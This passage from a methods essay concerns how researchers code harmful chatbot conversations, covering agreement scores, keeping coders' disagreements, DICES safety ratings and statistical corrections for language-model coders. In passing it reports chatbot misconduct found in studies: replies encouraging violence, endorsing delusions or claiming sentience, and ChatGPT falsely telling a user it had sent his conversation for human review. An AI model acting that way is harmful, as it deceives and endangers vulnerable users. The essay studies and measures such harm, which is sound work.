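In McDonald and colleagues' guidelines, the need for an agreement score depends on what the codes are for. Researchers don't need one when codes are a step towards themes, when a single researcher has special knowledge from long fieldwork, or when the people under study interpret their own data. Seeking agreement may do harm if it excludes the perspective of a marginalised group. McDonald and colleagues recommend considering a score when coders divide the material between them, when they apply codes fixed in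 advance, or when others may want to reuse the codes. They see a strong argument for using one if the findings depend on frequencies.

O'Connor and Joffe (2020) also take a middle position. A Virginia Tech teaching page, *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, cites them, along with McDonald and colleagues, for the advice that some studies should not report an agreement score. Halpin cites them for doubts about such scores in qualitative research, and also for the belief that multiple coders push one another to consider more readings.

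McDonald and colleagues are too generous in exempting binary codes, for which they say a single coder is probably enough because such coding is easy. Yes-or-no questions can be hard to answer, as the weak agreement on compulsive return in the Nguyen study showed. McDonald and colleagues rely on this exemption themselves. They calculated a kappa of 0.85 for deciding which papers to include, but none for the practices they counted in those papers. Deciding whether a paper describes a way of reaching agreement takes more judgement than spotting the word "kappa", so the 55% is less certain than the 13%.

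### From kinds of harm to percentages

The case for interpretation is strongest when researchers want to know what kinds of harm exist. One convincing conversation is enough to show that a companion chatbot can say it is having an affair, and readers can judge the quoted messages. Zhang and colleagues' first codebook had no category for such a message, and high agreement on its existing categories would not have revealed the gap. If an early list includes a doubtful kind of harm, later researchers can drop it.

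A percentage requires a decision about every conversation, including the doubtful ones that nobody quotes. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of Character.AI, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) reported an agreement score for the data they counted but not for the data they interpreted. They coded the text that users had written to define 2,468 chatbot characters, and reported a kappa of 0.82 across the codes. Among the 1,468 most popular characters, for example, they found that 63% of descriptions set up an intimate relationship with the user and 26% included an imbalance of power. They deliberately calculated no score for 2,078 Reddit posts about the platform, because they wanted to understand the range of users' experiences, not to quantify them.

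This is close to what McDonald and colleagues recommend, although the label on the first part is odd. Kieserman and colleagues call it "reflective thematic analysis", apparently meaning Braun and Clarke's method. Braun and Clarke treat a codebook combined with an agreement score as a sign of confusion, and they use a separate name, "coding reliability", for thematic analysis with a structured codebook and independent coders. That kind suits a study that reports percentages, so only the name is wrong. A more serious weakness is that one kappa covers all the codes. The researchers say that power imbalance was harder to agree on than unhealthy attachment, so the 26% probably deserves less confidence than the kappa of 0.82 suggests.

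The Reddit analysis also returns to comparing frequencies, but without giving the numbers. Kieserman and colleagues write that users' frustration at too little sexual behaviour was "far more common" than complaints about too much. The size of that difference depends on how coders classify cases like the user who wanted a character to fall in love slowly and got a marriage proposal after one compliment. The researchers discuss this post under unwanted sexual content, but another coder might see only a complaint about bad storytelling.

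After finding their six themes by discussion, Foote and colleagues also labelled the conversations for the presence of reflection and hostility. They reported that reflection rose from 12% to 34% after they redesigned the chatbots, while hostility fell from 29% to 11%. Both changes were statistically significant in chi-squared tests. The main text gives no agreement score for these labels.

Their idea of reflection ranges from simple self-awareness to full repentance, and includes a participant who enjoyed venting "vitriol" from the safety of a keyboard. Suppose that, in 100 conversations, 15 users express regret and another 20 describe their own hostility without regretting it. A coder who requires regret would report reflection in 15% of conversations, while one who accepts self-awareness would report it in 35%. A chi-squared test cannot reveal this problem, because it only tests whether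 chance could explain the difference between groups, assuming the labels are correct.

The comparison between the two designs is more trustworthy than either percentage. If the coders were equally generous to both, that would raise both figures, and random mistakes would tend to shrink a real difference. But the coders could probably recognise the new design from the chatbot's opening question. In one version, the chatbot asked users about something they had done online and were not proud of, so almost any sincere answer would look like reflection. Two coders might agree perfectly on those answers without learning much about whether the chatbot had made anyone more thoughtful.

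An interpretive researcher could reply that, in this example, a high agreement score would have given the 34% undeserved authority, especially if the second coder came from the same team. On this view, readers should take the percentage as a description of how these researchers read these conversations. Publishing the conversations would help more than publishing a coefficient, because anyone who doubted the reading could try another. Foote and colleagues plan to release their conversations in anonymised form.

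The reply is right about high scores but does not deal with low ones. A developer choosing between two chatbot designs will treat 12% and 34% as facts about the designs, whatever the researchers' philosophy. If a second coder would have reported half as much reflection, the developer needs to know. Foote and colleagues could have checked this without giving up their interpretive work. After settling on the six themes, they could have written down what counted as reflection and had two people separately label a fresh set of conversations before coding the rest.

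## The case for keeping coders' disagreements

When two coders disagree, content analysts suspect a fault in the codebook. Perspectivists argue that when competent people differ over whether a reply is harmful, the difference is information about the reply and its readers, and that publishing only the majority's answer discards it.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty developed this argument in the 2010s along with a method called CrowdTruth. They later co-wrote *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018), which traces disagreement to three possible sources: the coder, the text and the code. A careless coder, an ambiguous message and a badly defined code can all produce the same split. Majority voting treats every split as if the outvoted coders had made a mistake.

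*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak form of perspectivism, in which researchers collect several people's labels and then reduce them to one, from a strong form, in which they keep all the labels throughout the analysis. Nguyen and colleagues used the weak form when they settled their codes by majority vote. If they had kept every coder's labels, readers could see whether any coder had applied any of the 13 harm codes that ended up without a case.

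Basile and colleagues extend the argument beyond matters of taste. They cite a kappa of 0.25 among pathologists grading ovarian tumours, a task that most people would consider objective.

### One reply, ten coders

Suppose a widower tells a chatbot that his late wife picks songs for him on the radio, and the chatbot replies, "She chose tonight's song for you." Ten coders decide whether the reply is harmful. Six have no experience of psychosis and read it as kindness to a grieving man. The other four have each cared for a relative whose psychosis began with messages from the radio, and mark it as harmful.

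A second reply also divides the coders 6 to 4, but this time two of the four carers and two of the other six coders mark it.

| | Radio reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Mean (harmful = 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Carers who marked harm | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Others who marked harm | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

A reader who sees only the majority label would not know that anyone objected. The mean shows that four people did, but it is the same for both replies. Only the group-wise report links objecting to the radio reply with experience of psychosis.

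The majority label also depends on whom the researchers recruited. If there were six carers and four others, and each group held the same opinions as before, the majority would call the radio reply harmful and the mean would rise to 0.60.

The share of replies counted as harmful also depends on how a report summarises the coders' labels. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 chatbot replies in a log divide the coders as the radio reply did, and everyone agrees that the rest are harmless. The majority label is then "harmless" for every reply, which gives a share of 0%. The average coder marks 2% as harmful, and the carers mark 5%.

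Reports by group can mislead when researchers search for patterns. If the four "harmful" labels had been assigned to coders at random, the chance that all four would come from the four carers is 1 in 210. Someone who searched 350 replies with a 6 to 4 split would therefore expect to find one or two such cases by chance. Researchers need to choose the groups before they see the labels, and test for a difference across all the replies.

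### From stored labels to minority verdicts

The first step is to store one row for every coder and unit, with the coder's identifier and any background information the coder agreed to share. Basile and colleagues also recommend recording how confident the coder was and offering a "none of these" option. For a yes-or-no code, they suggest at least 12 coders per unit so that a majority can be statistically significant. If coders answered at random, a 10 to 2 split would be unlikely, but a 6 to 4 split among ten would not.

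Researchers who keep each coder's label can publish the distribution of labels for each unit, such as four "harmful" and six "not harmful". They can also train a model on the distributions or on the individual coders. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants predicted the share of coders who would choose each label and, in a separate task, the label a particular coder would choose. The second task is possible only if the dataset records who gave which label.

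CrowdTruth adds weights to the distribution. It represents each coder's answers as a row of ones and zeros. It then scores coders by how closely their rows match other people's, units by how well their coders agree, and codes by how often a second coder applies them when the first one has. Every score starts at 1. The program recalculates each kind of score using the other two as weights, and repeats this until the scores stabilize. Disagreeing about a confusing message therefore lowers a coder's score less than disagreeing about a clear one. The final score for a code on a unit is the share of coders who chose it, weighted by the coders' scores.

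This weighting can reduce the disagreement that perspectivists want to keep. Suppose the ten coders split the same way on every message. After the first round, the four carers each have a score of about 0.15 and the other six about 0.43, so the weighted share for "harmful" falls from 40% to 19%. Further rounds would lower it more. Dumitrache and colleagues note that the agreement scores can help to identify communities of like-minded coders, but researchers must look for them before applying the weights. *Balancing Quality and Variation: Spam Filtering Distorts Data Label Distributions* (2025) identifies the same danger for projects that use such scores to remove coders altogether.

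The last step is to report minority verdicts by listing the units on which most members of a group disagreed with the overall majority, along with the group's size and its members' reasons. Four carers are too few to represent carers in general, but a developer can still read their reasons.

### What DICES found

The best-known test of these ideas on chatbot conversations is DICES, a public dataset. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), coders judged the chatbot's last reply in conversations of at most five turns in which people had tried to provoke it into unsafe replies.

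| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Coders recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Labels per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Coders later excluded | 13 | 19 |

In the smaller set, every coder judged every conversation, and the researchers aimed for equal numbers of coders in each combination of age and ethnicity. Each coder answered 16 safety questions, and a "yes" to any of them labelled the conversation "unsafe". Of the labels from the 104 coders who remained, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

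A conversation's safety rating can depend heavily on who codes it. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 coders called this conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. The unsafe share was 70% among the 23 Black coders and 36% among the 25 White coders. Most projects use only three to five coders per conversation. Three drawn at random from the Black coders would have produced a majority for "unsafe" about 79% of the time, compared with 29% for three drawn from the White coders.

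Few differences were that large across the whole dataset. When Homan and colleagues analysed both sets together, neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations of the two did. They estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than either White men or White women to call one safe. They also report a strong effect of age, but the result can't be used as it stands because their text and a figure caption give opposite directions for it.

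Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked instead at whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. They divided the agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that the group shares a view to some degree. To see which results could be due to chance, they shuffled the coders' demographic profiles many times and recalculated the ratios.

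| Group in DICES-350 | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine coders (Latino or Latina) | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

Only the ratio for the nine White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool.

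The gap between the public and the company's own safety experts was clearer. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' label on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The labels alone don't show whether the crowd missed something or the experts were applying company rules that the public does not share.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, concludes that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The evidence from DICES is mixed. On the lynching conversation, the majority rating matched that of most Black coders and went against that of most White coders. When coders disagree, a majority vote always discards some coders' ratings, but whose ratings it discards depends on the pool of coders and the conversation.

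### Reanalyses from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have used DICES to study why people disagreed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) described each conversation by its features, such as "the model changes the subject". For each coder, the researchers used a program to find a short set of rules that reproduced the coder's labels from those features, then compared these rules with ones learned from the experts' labels.

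Some coders had apparently misunderstood the task, calling a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote even when the chatbot's reply was harmless. Others seemed to have found a gap in the instructions, which did not say whether changing the subject is a safe response to a hateful remark. These coders rejected such replies, although the experts accepted them. Some coders also considered the chatbot's friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics an invitation to continue.

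The same method also showed differences between groups. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the conversation unsafe, while older coders were more likely to accept it. Most demographic groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

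These results support the claim that majority labels hide differences, but the method finds only one kind of difference. Its rules can label a conversation unsafe but never safe, so it cannot explain why a group would accept something the majority condemns. Oesterling and colleagues also used the labels of all 123 coders, including 19 whom the original team had excluded for poor work, so some of the misunderstandings may come from those 19.

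*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used DICES-350 to test whether a language model could replace one member of a panel of three coders without noticeably reducing agreement. Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool, but only one of them also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latine coders, the only ethnic group with a significant shared view in the GRASP analysis, and a developer who tested only on the whole pool would have missed those failures.

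There is less new evidence from human coders. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) expands the DICES prompts across 14 areas of safety, but language models supplied the new ratings, so it cannot show whether groups of people differ. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) covers human ratings of AI-generated images. Gen Z coders as a whole had a ratio of only 1.03 on the GRASP measure, while Black Gen Z coders had 1.38. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) attributes three psychiatrists' disagreements about chatbot replies to coherent but incompatible clinical approaches. None of these studies used long conversations with a companion chatbot, where coders would have to judge dependence or a slowly growing delusion.

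### Groups that disagree inside

Critics can accept that people differ and still doubt that demographic groups explain much of the difference. The highest agreement that Prabhakaran and colleagues report within any group in DICES-350 is an alpha of 0.238, among Latine women, so even members of the same group often disagreed. Asian women agreed more with people outside their group than with each other, as did White women, so a single figure for "the view of White women" would hide much of the disagreement among them.

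Perspectivists can reply that this is a reason to keep individual labels, so that anyone can group the coders differently later. The groups in DICES are also only stand-ins for experience. For chat logs about delusion or dependence, it would make more sense to recruit people who have been through psychosis, their relatives, clinicians and satisfied users of companion apps. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), on hate speech, similarly recommends that members of the communities under attack review the messages, but adds that this should not shift the burden of moderation onto the people the content hurts most. The same concern applies to asking someone who has recovered from a delusion to read hundreds of messages about other people's delusions.

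### When someone has to decide

A developer has to decide whether or not a chatbot may send the radio reply, even when coders disagree about it. Regulators also need one rule to compare two products. Omar and colleagues accept that most labelling projects need a single target for each item, because they aim to train or evaluate a model. They argue that the judgement coders share matters more for those projects than the variation between them.

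A developer that keeps each coder's label can still make a decision, and it can choose the rule openly and adjust it to how much harm a mistake would do. If the chatbot would only ask the widower how he has been sleeping, one group's objection may be enough. Ending the conversation could hurt him, so the developer might require agreement across groups before doing that. If the developer keeps only the majority label, it has to apply the same threshold to both responses.

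Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those learned from the majority, so that the system would flag whatever any group considers harmful. This protects minorities who see a danger others miss. But adding a group can never reduce the number of flagged replies, so a minority that found the radio reply comforting could not stop it from being flagged.

### Telling error from a difference of view

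The most serious weakness of perspectivism is that a careless label and a sincere minority view look the same in the data. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that DICES cannot yet separate them. Its scoring rule makes the problem worse, because a single "yes" on any of the 16 questions marks a conversation as unsafe. If a coder wrongly ticked "yes" on each question 2% of the time, independently, about 28% of safe conversations would be labelled unsafe.

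Excluding unreliable coders helps, but a dataset meant to preserve disagreement should not treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability. The DICES team looked for coders who worked suspiciously fast or gave the same answer throughout. Homan and colleagues add that the team also flagged coders who disagreed with others unusually often, although it inspected each case by hand before excluding anyone. In DICES-350 the exclusions removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women, though the men may simply have been less careful.

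A fairer check is to slip 20 earlier messages into a later batch and see whether each coder gives the same answers. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this for subjective tasks. It gives the example of favourite ice cream flavours, where people need not agree with one another but each should be consistent. If the carers mark the radio reply again a week later, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But this check would miss a coder who always codes the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, because their answers would also be consistent.

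Written reasons can expose that mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had people label whether one sentence follows from another and explain every label. The coders then judged whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. They counted a label with a valid reason as real variation and a label without one as an error. For the radio reply, "he sounds unwell" would be a poor reason for coding the chatbot's behaviour, while "it confirms that the radio is sending him messages" would be a good one. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision, so a good reason shows that a label is defensible but not necessarily why the coder chose it.

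The third check is to clarify the definition and have the same people code again, separately. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), specific criteria raised agreement on whether tweets were toxic. A second attempt can also raise agreement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two coders rated 250 texts again after low initial agreement, and their new ratings correlated at 0.68. Each coder's new ratings correlated less strongly with their own first ratings, which suggests that much of the original disagreement was unstable. Some of the improvement would be expected anyway, since very large differences on a first attempt are often partly accidental.

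If coders stop disagreeing after a definition is clarified, the old wording may have caused the disagreement. But a new definition can also produce agreement by deciding the disputed question for them. Suppose the revised codebook says that believing in messages from the dead is religious and therefore not delusional. All ten coders could then leave the radio reply unmarked, even though the carers still think it dangerous. Researchers can detect this by asking coders both whether each reply meets the written definition and whether they consider it harmful.

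## The case for a language model as the coder, and how its errors change the totals

Many chat logs are too long for even one person to code, let alone the dozen coders per message that perspectivists would like. The 19 users in the study by Moore and colleagues exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots. Of the study's 28 codes, 18 apply to the chatbot's messages and ten to the user's. If each side wrote half the messages, coding them all would take about 5.5 million yes-or-no decisions. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than seven years of full-time work, so the team used a language model instead.

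The best argument for using a language model as the coder is that human coders would have to read a sample instead, and a sample can miss the worst messages. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts, about one in every 2,800 user messages. A team that read 5,000 randomly chosen user messages could have expected to find about two.

A model gets the same written instructions for every message, whereas human coders get tired, and people who divide a log between them bring different habits to their shares. If researchers improve a definition halfway through, they can use the model to recode the whole log. They can also publish the prompt for other teams to use, as Moore's team did. Using a model also means that fewer strangers have to read the users' messages.

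Model coders can also handle the volume of simulated conversations. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play people with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder in 1,674 exchanges with Replika. A model then coded the replies and marked 15.2% as harmful.

However, the coding is not fully repeatable. Moore's team used a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, which Google can change or withdraw. They also left the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at its default of 1, so a second run could score some messages differently.

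### Turning a codebook into a prompt

To develop the first codes, five members of Moore's team read samples of the logs and the first three complete logs, discussed the themes they noticed, and consulted clinical questionnaires for psychosis. The team started with 53 codes. In three rounds, people and the model coded the same messages, and the team rewrote the codebook where they disagreed. The final codebook had 28 codes.

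Some of the final exclusions seem to have been added to fix mistakes from those rounds. For example, the codes for chatbot messages exclude a poem that the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else. Without this exclusion, a model could code "I love you" in such a poem as the chatbot declaring love to the user.

The prompt gives the model one code at a time, with its description and examples, followed by the target message and the three messages before it. It requires a short rationale, exact quotations from the message and a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the pattern is clearly absent, 5 means the case is borderline, and 10 means the pattern is unmistakable. The model writes the rationale before the score, so it can take the rationale into account when scoring. The quotations let a person check the decision quickly.

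The team then converted the scores into "present" or "absent", using a cutoff of 7 for most codes and 9 for all those concerning self-harm or violence and for four others. The higher cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. A score of 8 therefore counts as present for grand significance but absent for encouraging suicide.

### What the human check found

To check the model, the team drew 560 messages, 20 for each code, of which ten were messages the model had marked and ten were chosen at random. Three people from a pool of seven research team members judged each message without seeing the model's answer. Fleiss' kappa among the human judges was 0.613, and Cohen's kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.566.

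Those two figures are close, but they don't show that the model erred mostly by marking too many messages. It missed 8 of the 191 messages that the human majority marked, and it marked 116 that the majority rejected. Half the messages in the sample were chosen because the model had marked them, so the random half better represents the logs as a whole. In that half, the model marked 49 of 280 messages and the human majority marked 25.

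The errors were also very uneven across codes. In this table, the first column of figures is an average over the 19 users.

| Code for the chatbot's messages | Share marked by the model | Marked messages in the check | Upheld by the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 14 | 13 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 12 | 11 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 12 | 9 |
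| Misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 14 | 5 |
| Ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 13 | 4 |
| Encourages or enables violence | 0.1% | 10 | 3 |
| Dismisses counterevidence | 2.7% | 0 | – |

The figure for sentience is probably sound, but the one for grand significance is probably too high. If people would uphold 4 in 13 of all the marked messages, the share falls from 37.5% to about 12%, though with so few messages checked it could be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The three coders also found this code hard, and they did not all agree that it was present in any of the 20 messages.

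The check included no messages that reached the final cutoff for dismissing counterevidence, perhaps because the team raised the cutoff after drawing the sample. The model marked 6,145 messages in the full logs as dismissing counterevidence, so no checked example supports that total.

The human majority was not always right either. In one message, the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground. The model marked this as misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities, but two of the team's coders rejected that label. When the team reviewed the disagreements, it decided that the two coders had probably been wrong.

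That code is also difficult because the transcript may not contain the answer. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes the log of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks wanted to report this, ChatGPT told him that it had sent the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do so. A person or model coding from the log alone would have had to guess whether ChatGPT's claim was true.

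### The crisis messages

Moore's team did not rely on the model alone to code users' most serious messages. Two members reread all 81 messages that it had marked for suicidal thoughts and upheld 69. They upheld 82 of the 133 that it had marked for violent thoughts. Using the model as a filter for human readers is sensible, but the rereading removes only false alarms. Nobody reread the unmarked messages, and with a cutoff of 9 the model probably missed some. The team also points out that people have many euphemisms for suicide.

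The chatbot's replies were not reread in the same way. The study reports that after a user expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or enabled violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage gives 17% for encouragement, but the study's chart and Moore and colleagues' summary of the published version both give 33.3%. The 17% is probably the discouragement figure, used there by mistake.

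Even the correct figure, about 28 of the 82 messages after a small statistical adjustment, is less reliable than it looks. It counts any encouragement in the next three messages, so one reply can count against two violent messages in a row. In the human check, the majority upheld only three of the ten messages that the model had marked as encouraging violence. The model may do better straight after an explicit threat, when replies are harder to misread. But it marked only 179 replies as encouraging violence in all the logs, few enough for two people to reread.

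The study also reports in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest and in another that 15 did. According to its tables, 15 is the number of users with at least five such messages. The larger figure presumably counts anyone with at least one. The published summary uses 15, which is the safer choice. If the model wrongly marked one message in 1,000 for each code, a user who wrote 3,000 messages would have about three false marks per code, so almost every long log would seem to contain almost every code. A threshold of five helps with a log of that length, but not much with the longest one, which has 121,415 messages.

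### How errors move a total

Two error rates determine how far a total goes wrong. Recall is the share of true cases that the coder marks. The false-positive rate is the share of all other messages that the coder marks by mistake. Together with prevalence, they give the share that researchers will observe:

observed share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages contain some harm, a prevalence of 0.1%. A model finds 90% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the other messages as harmful. It marks 90 real cases and 999 false ones, so the measured prevalence is 1.09%, about 11 times the true figure, even though the model coded 99% of the messages correctly.

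The same model does much better with a common code:

| True prevalence | Observed share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 11 times too high |
| 1% | 1.89% | nearly twice too high |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | none |
| 30% | 27.7% | slightly too low |

At 9.1%, the false marks happen to equal the missed cases. Below that the model overcounts, and above it the model undercounts.

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) ran into this problem in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, even though people found the code easy to apply. Two people sorted 500 negative reviews of Replika by whether they concerned sexual harassment, and reached a kappa of 0.994. GPT-3.5 then marked 1,040 of 35,105 reviews as complaints of harassment by the chatbot. The researchers reread those 1,040 and rejected 240, or 23%, although the 240 were only about 0.7% of the reviews that contained no such complaint. In Moore's logs, the false-positive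 rate for violent thoughts was even lower, roughly 0.03% of user messages, but 38% of the marks were wrong.

False positives also distort comparisons between chatbots. If one chatbot produces a harmful message 0.1% of the time and another 0.2%, the error rates above give observed shares of 1.09% and 1.18%. The second chatbot's rate then appears only 8% higher, when it is actually double. Errors can also create a difference where none exists, if the coding model makes more mistakes on one chatbot's style. Suppose both chatbots have a true rate of 0.1%, but the second writes so much role-play that the model's false-positive rate on its messages rises to 2%. Its observed share is then 2.09%, about twice that of the first.

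The same arithmetic applies to one person's log. Adler ran OpenAI's published classifiers on Brooks's log, which is over a million words long, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 of 10,000 harmless messages. The flags are therefore evidence against ChatGPT only to the extent that they are more frequent than in ordinary conversations.

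### Working back to the true share

If researchers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the result to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

prevalence = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives 0.1%, the correct answer. In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from messages that people have coded, and a small mistake can make the corrected figure badly wrong. If they estimate the false-positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the answer roughly doubles, to 0.21%, and if they estimate it at 1.1%, the answer is negative.

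*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which is reasonable, but an estimate of zero does not mean that the harm is absent. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would need to code about 38,000 harmless messages. For a rare harm, it makes more sense to reread everything the model marked and search separately for harmful messages it missed.

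The correction also fails when the model barely separates harmful messages from harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, the recall minus the false-positive rate, is small. With a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 40%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share.

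If a model marks no cases, there is no share to correct for the ones it missed. This happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of chatbots that carry out transactions. The study also warns against using recall measured on one unit to correct a share of another. A model might find something delusional in 90% of delusional conversations and still miss most of the delusional messages in them.

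The way a team chooses its checked messages matters as well. In Moore's full check, the model marked 31% of the messages that people rejected, compared with 12% in the random half. Anyone who put 31% into the formula would get a negative share for claims of sentience, although people upheld 13 of the 14 marked messages. When a team picks messages because the model marked them, it needs a different calculation:

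prevalence = share marked × proportion upheld + share unmarked × proportion missed

The 37.5% for grand significance becomes 12% because people upheld 4 of 13 marked messages and found no misses among the seven unmarked ones. Seven messages are too few to rule out many misses elsewhere.

Both corrections assume that the error rates in the check hold for the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* states this assumption. It used a model to judge whether 65,704 pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar, after checking the model on 164 pairs. To calculate the margin of error, it resampled whole papers and varied the two error rates. In a study of chat logs, the equivalent would be to resample whole users. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a ready-made confidence interval and a way to allocate the human coding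 that narrows it.

### Combining a few human codes with many model codes

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the human codes and use the model to sharpen them. People code a random sample, and the model codes both the sample and the rest of the log. For a simple percentage, the estimate is:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (model share in rest of log − model share in sample)

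Suppose people code 500 messages from a log of 100,000 and mark 11% of them. The model marks 20% of the same 500 and 18% of the other 99,500. The sample seems to contain slightly more of the pattern than the log does, so with λ set to 1, the estimate drops by two percentage points, from 11% to 9%. The model's overmarking cancels out because it raises both of the model's percentages.

The multiplier λ sets the model's weight. At 0 the researchers ignore the model, and at 0.5 the estimate would be 10%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. But an inaccurate model adds noise, which could make the original method less precise than the human codes alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing λ from the data.

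A model's codes improve a human estimate more when they correlate more strongly with the human codes. In the random half of Moore's check, the correlation was about 0.48 across all the codes. At that level, having a model code an entire log improves the estimate about as much as having people code 30% more messages. At a correlation of 0.9, it would help about as much as having people code five times as many messages. A mediocre model coder can therefore be indispensable for finding rare messages but add little to an estimate of how common a pattern is.

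Researchers often want to relate codes to another variable, for instance to test whether delusional messages become more frequent late at night. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning for such questions. Researchers select messages for human coding with a known probability, say 1 in 100. For each selected message, they subtract the model's code from the human code, multiply the difference by 100 and add the result to the model's code, so that the correction also represents the 99 messages nobody checked. They then run their analysis on the corrected values.

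Across 18 tasks, this method showed little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with only 25 human codes, the intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time, even on the tasks where the model did worst. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a way to reduce human coding further, in which people code more of the items where the model reports low confidence and the estimate is then adjusted for this uneven sampling.

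The original version of design-based supervised learning handles codes only when they are the outcome to be explained. Moore's team instead used codes as the explanatory variable and conversation length as the outcome. They found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same point. Random coding errors would usually make such a link look weaker. But if the model tends to mislabel the florid language of long conversations as romantic interest, its errors would make the link look stronger.

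All these methods treat the human codes as correct. A corrected total estimates what the human coders would have reported if they had read every conversation, including any mistakes they share. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to human codes that contain errors. Correcting the total doesn't change the individual labels, so a company that wants to step in when a user is in danger still has to deal with the false alarms one by one.

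### When another model or prompt changes the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often using a model as the coder leads researchers to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, mostly on texts such as tweets, news and party manifestos, with at least five prompts per task. They then used the models' codes to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human codes.

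GPT-4o did best. When the human codes showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's codes showed one 26% of the time. When the human codes did show a difference, GPT-4o's codes missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. With the two kinds of hypothesis weighted equally, GPT-4o's codes led to the wrong conclusion in 31% of cases. For the smallest models the error rate was 50%, barely below the 53% for random labels.

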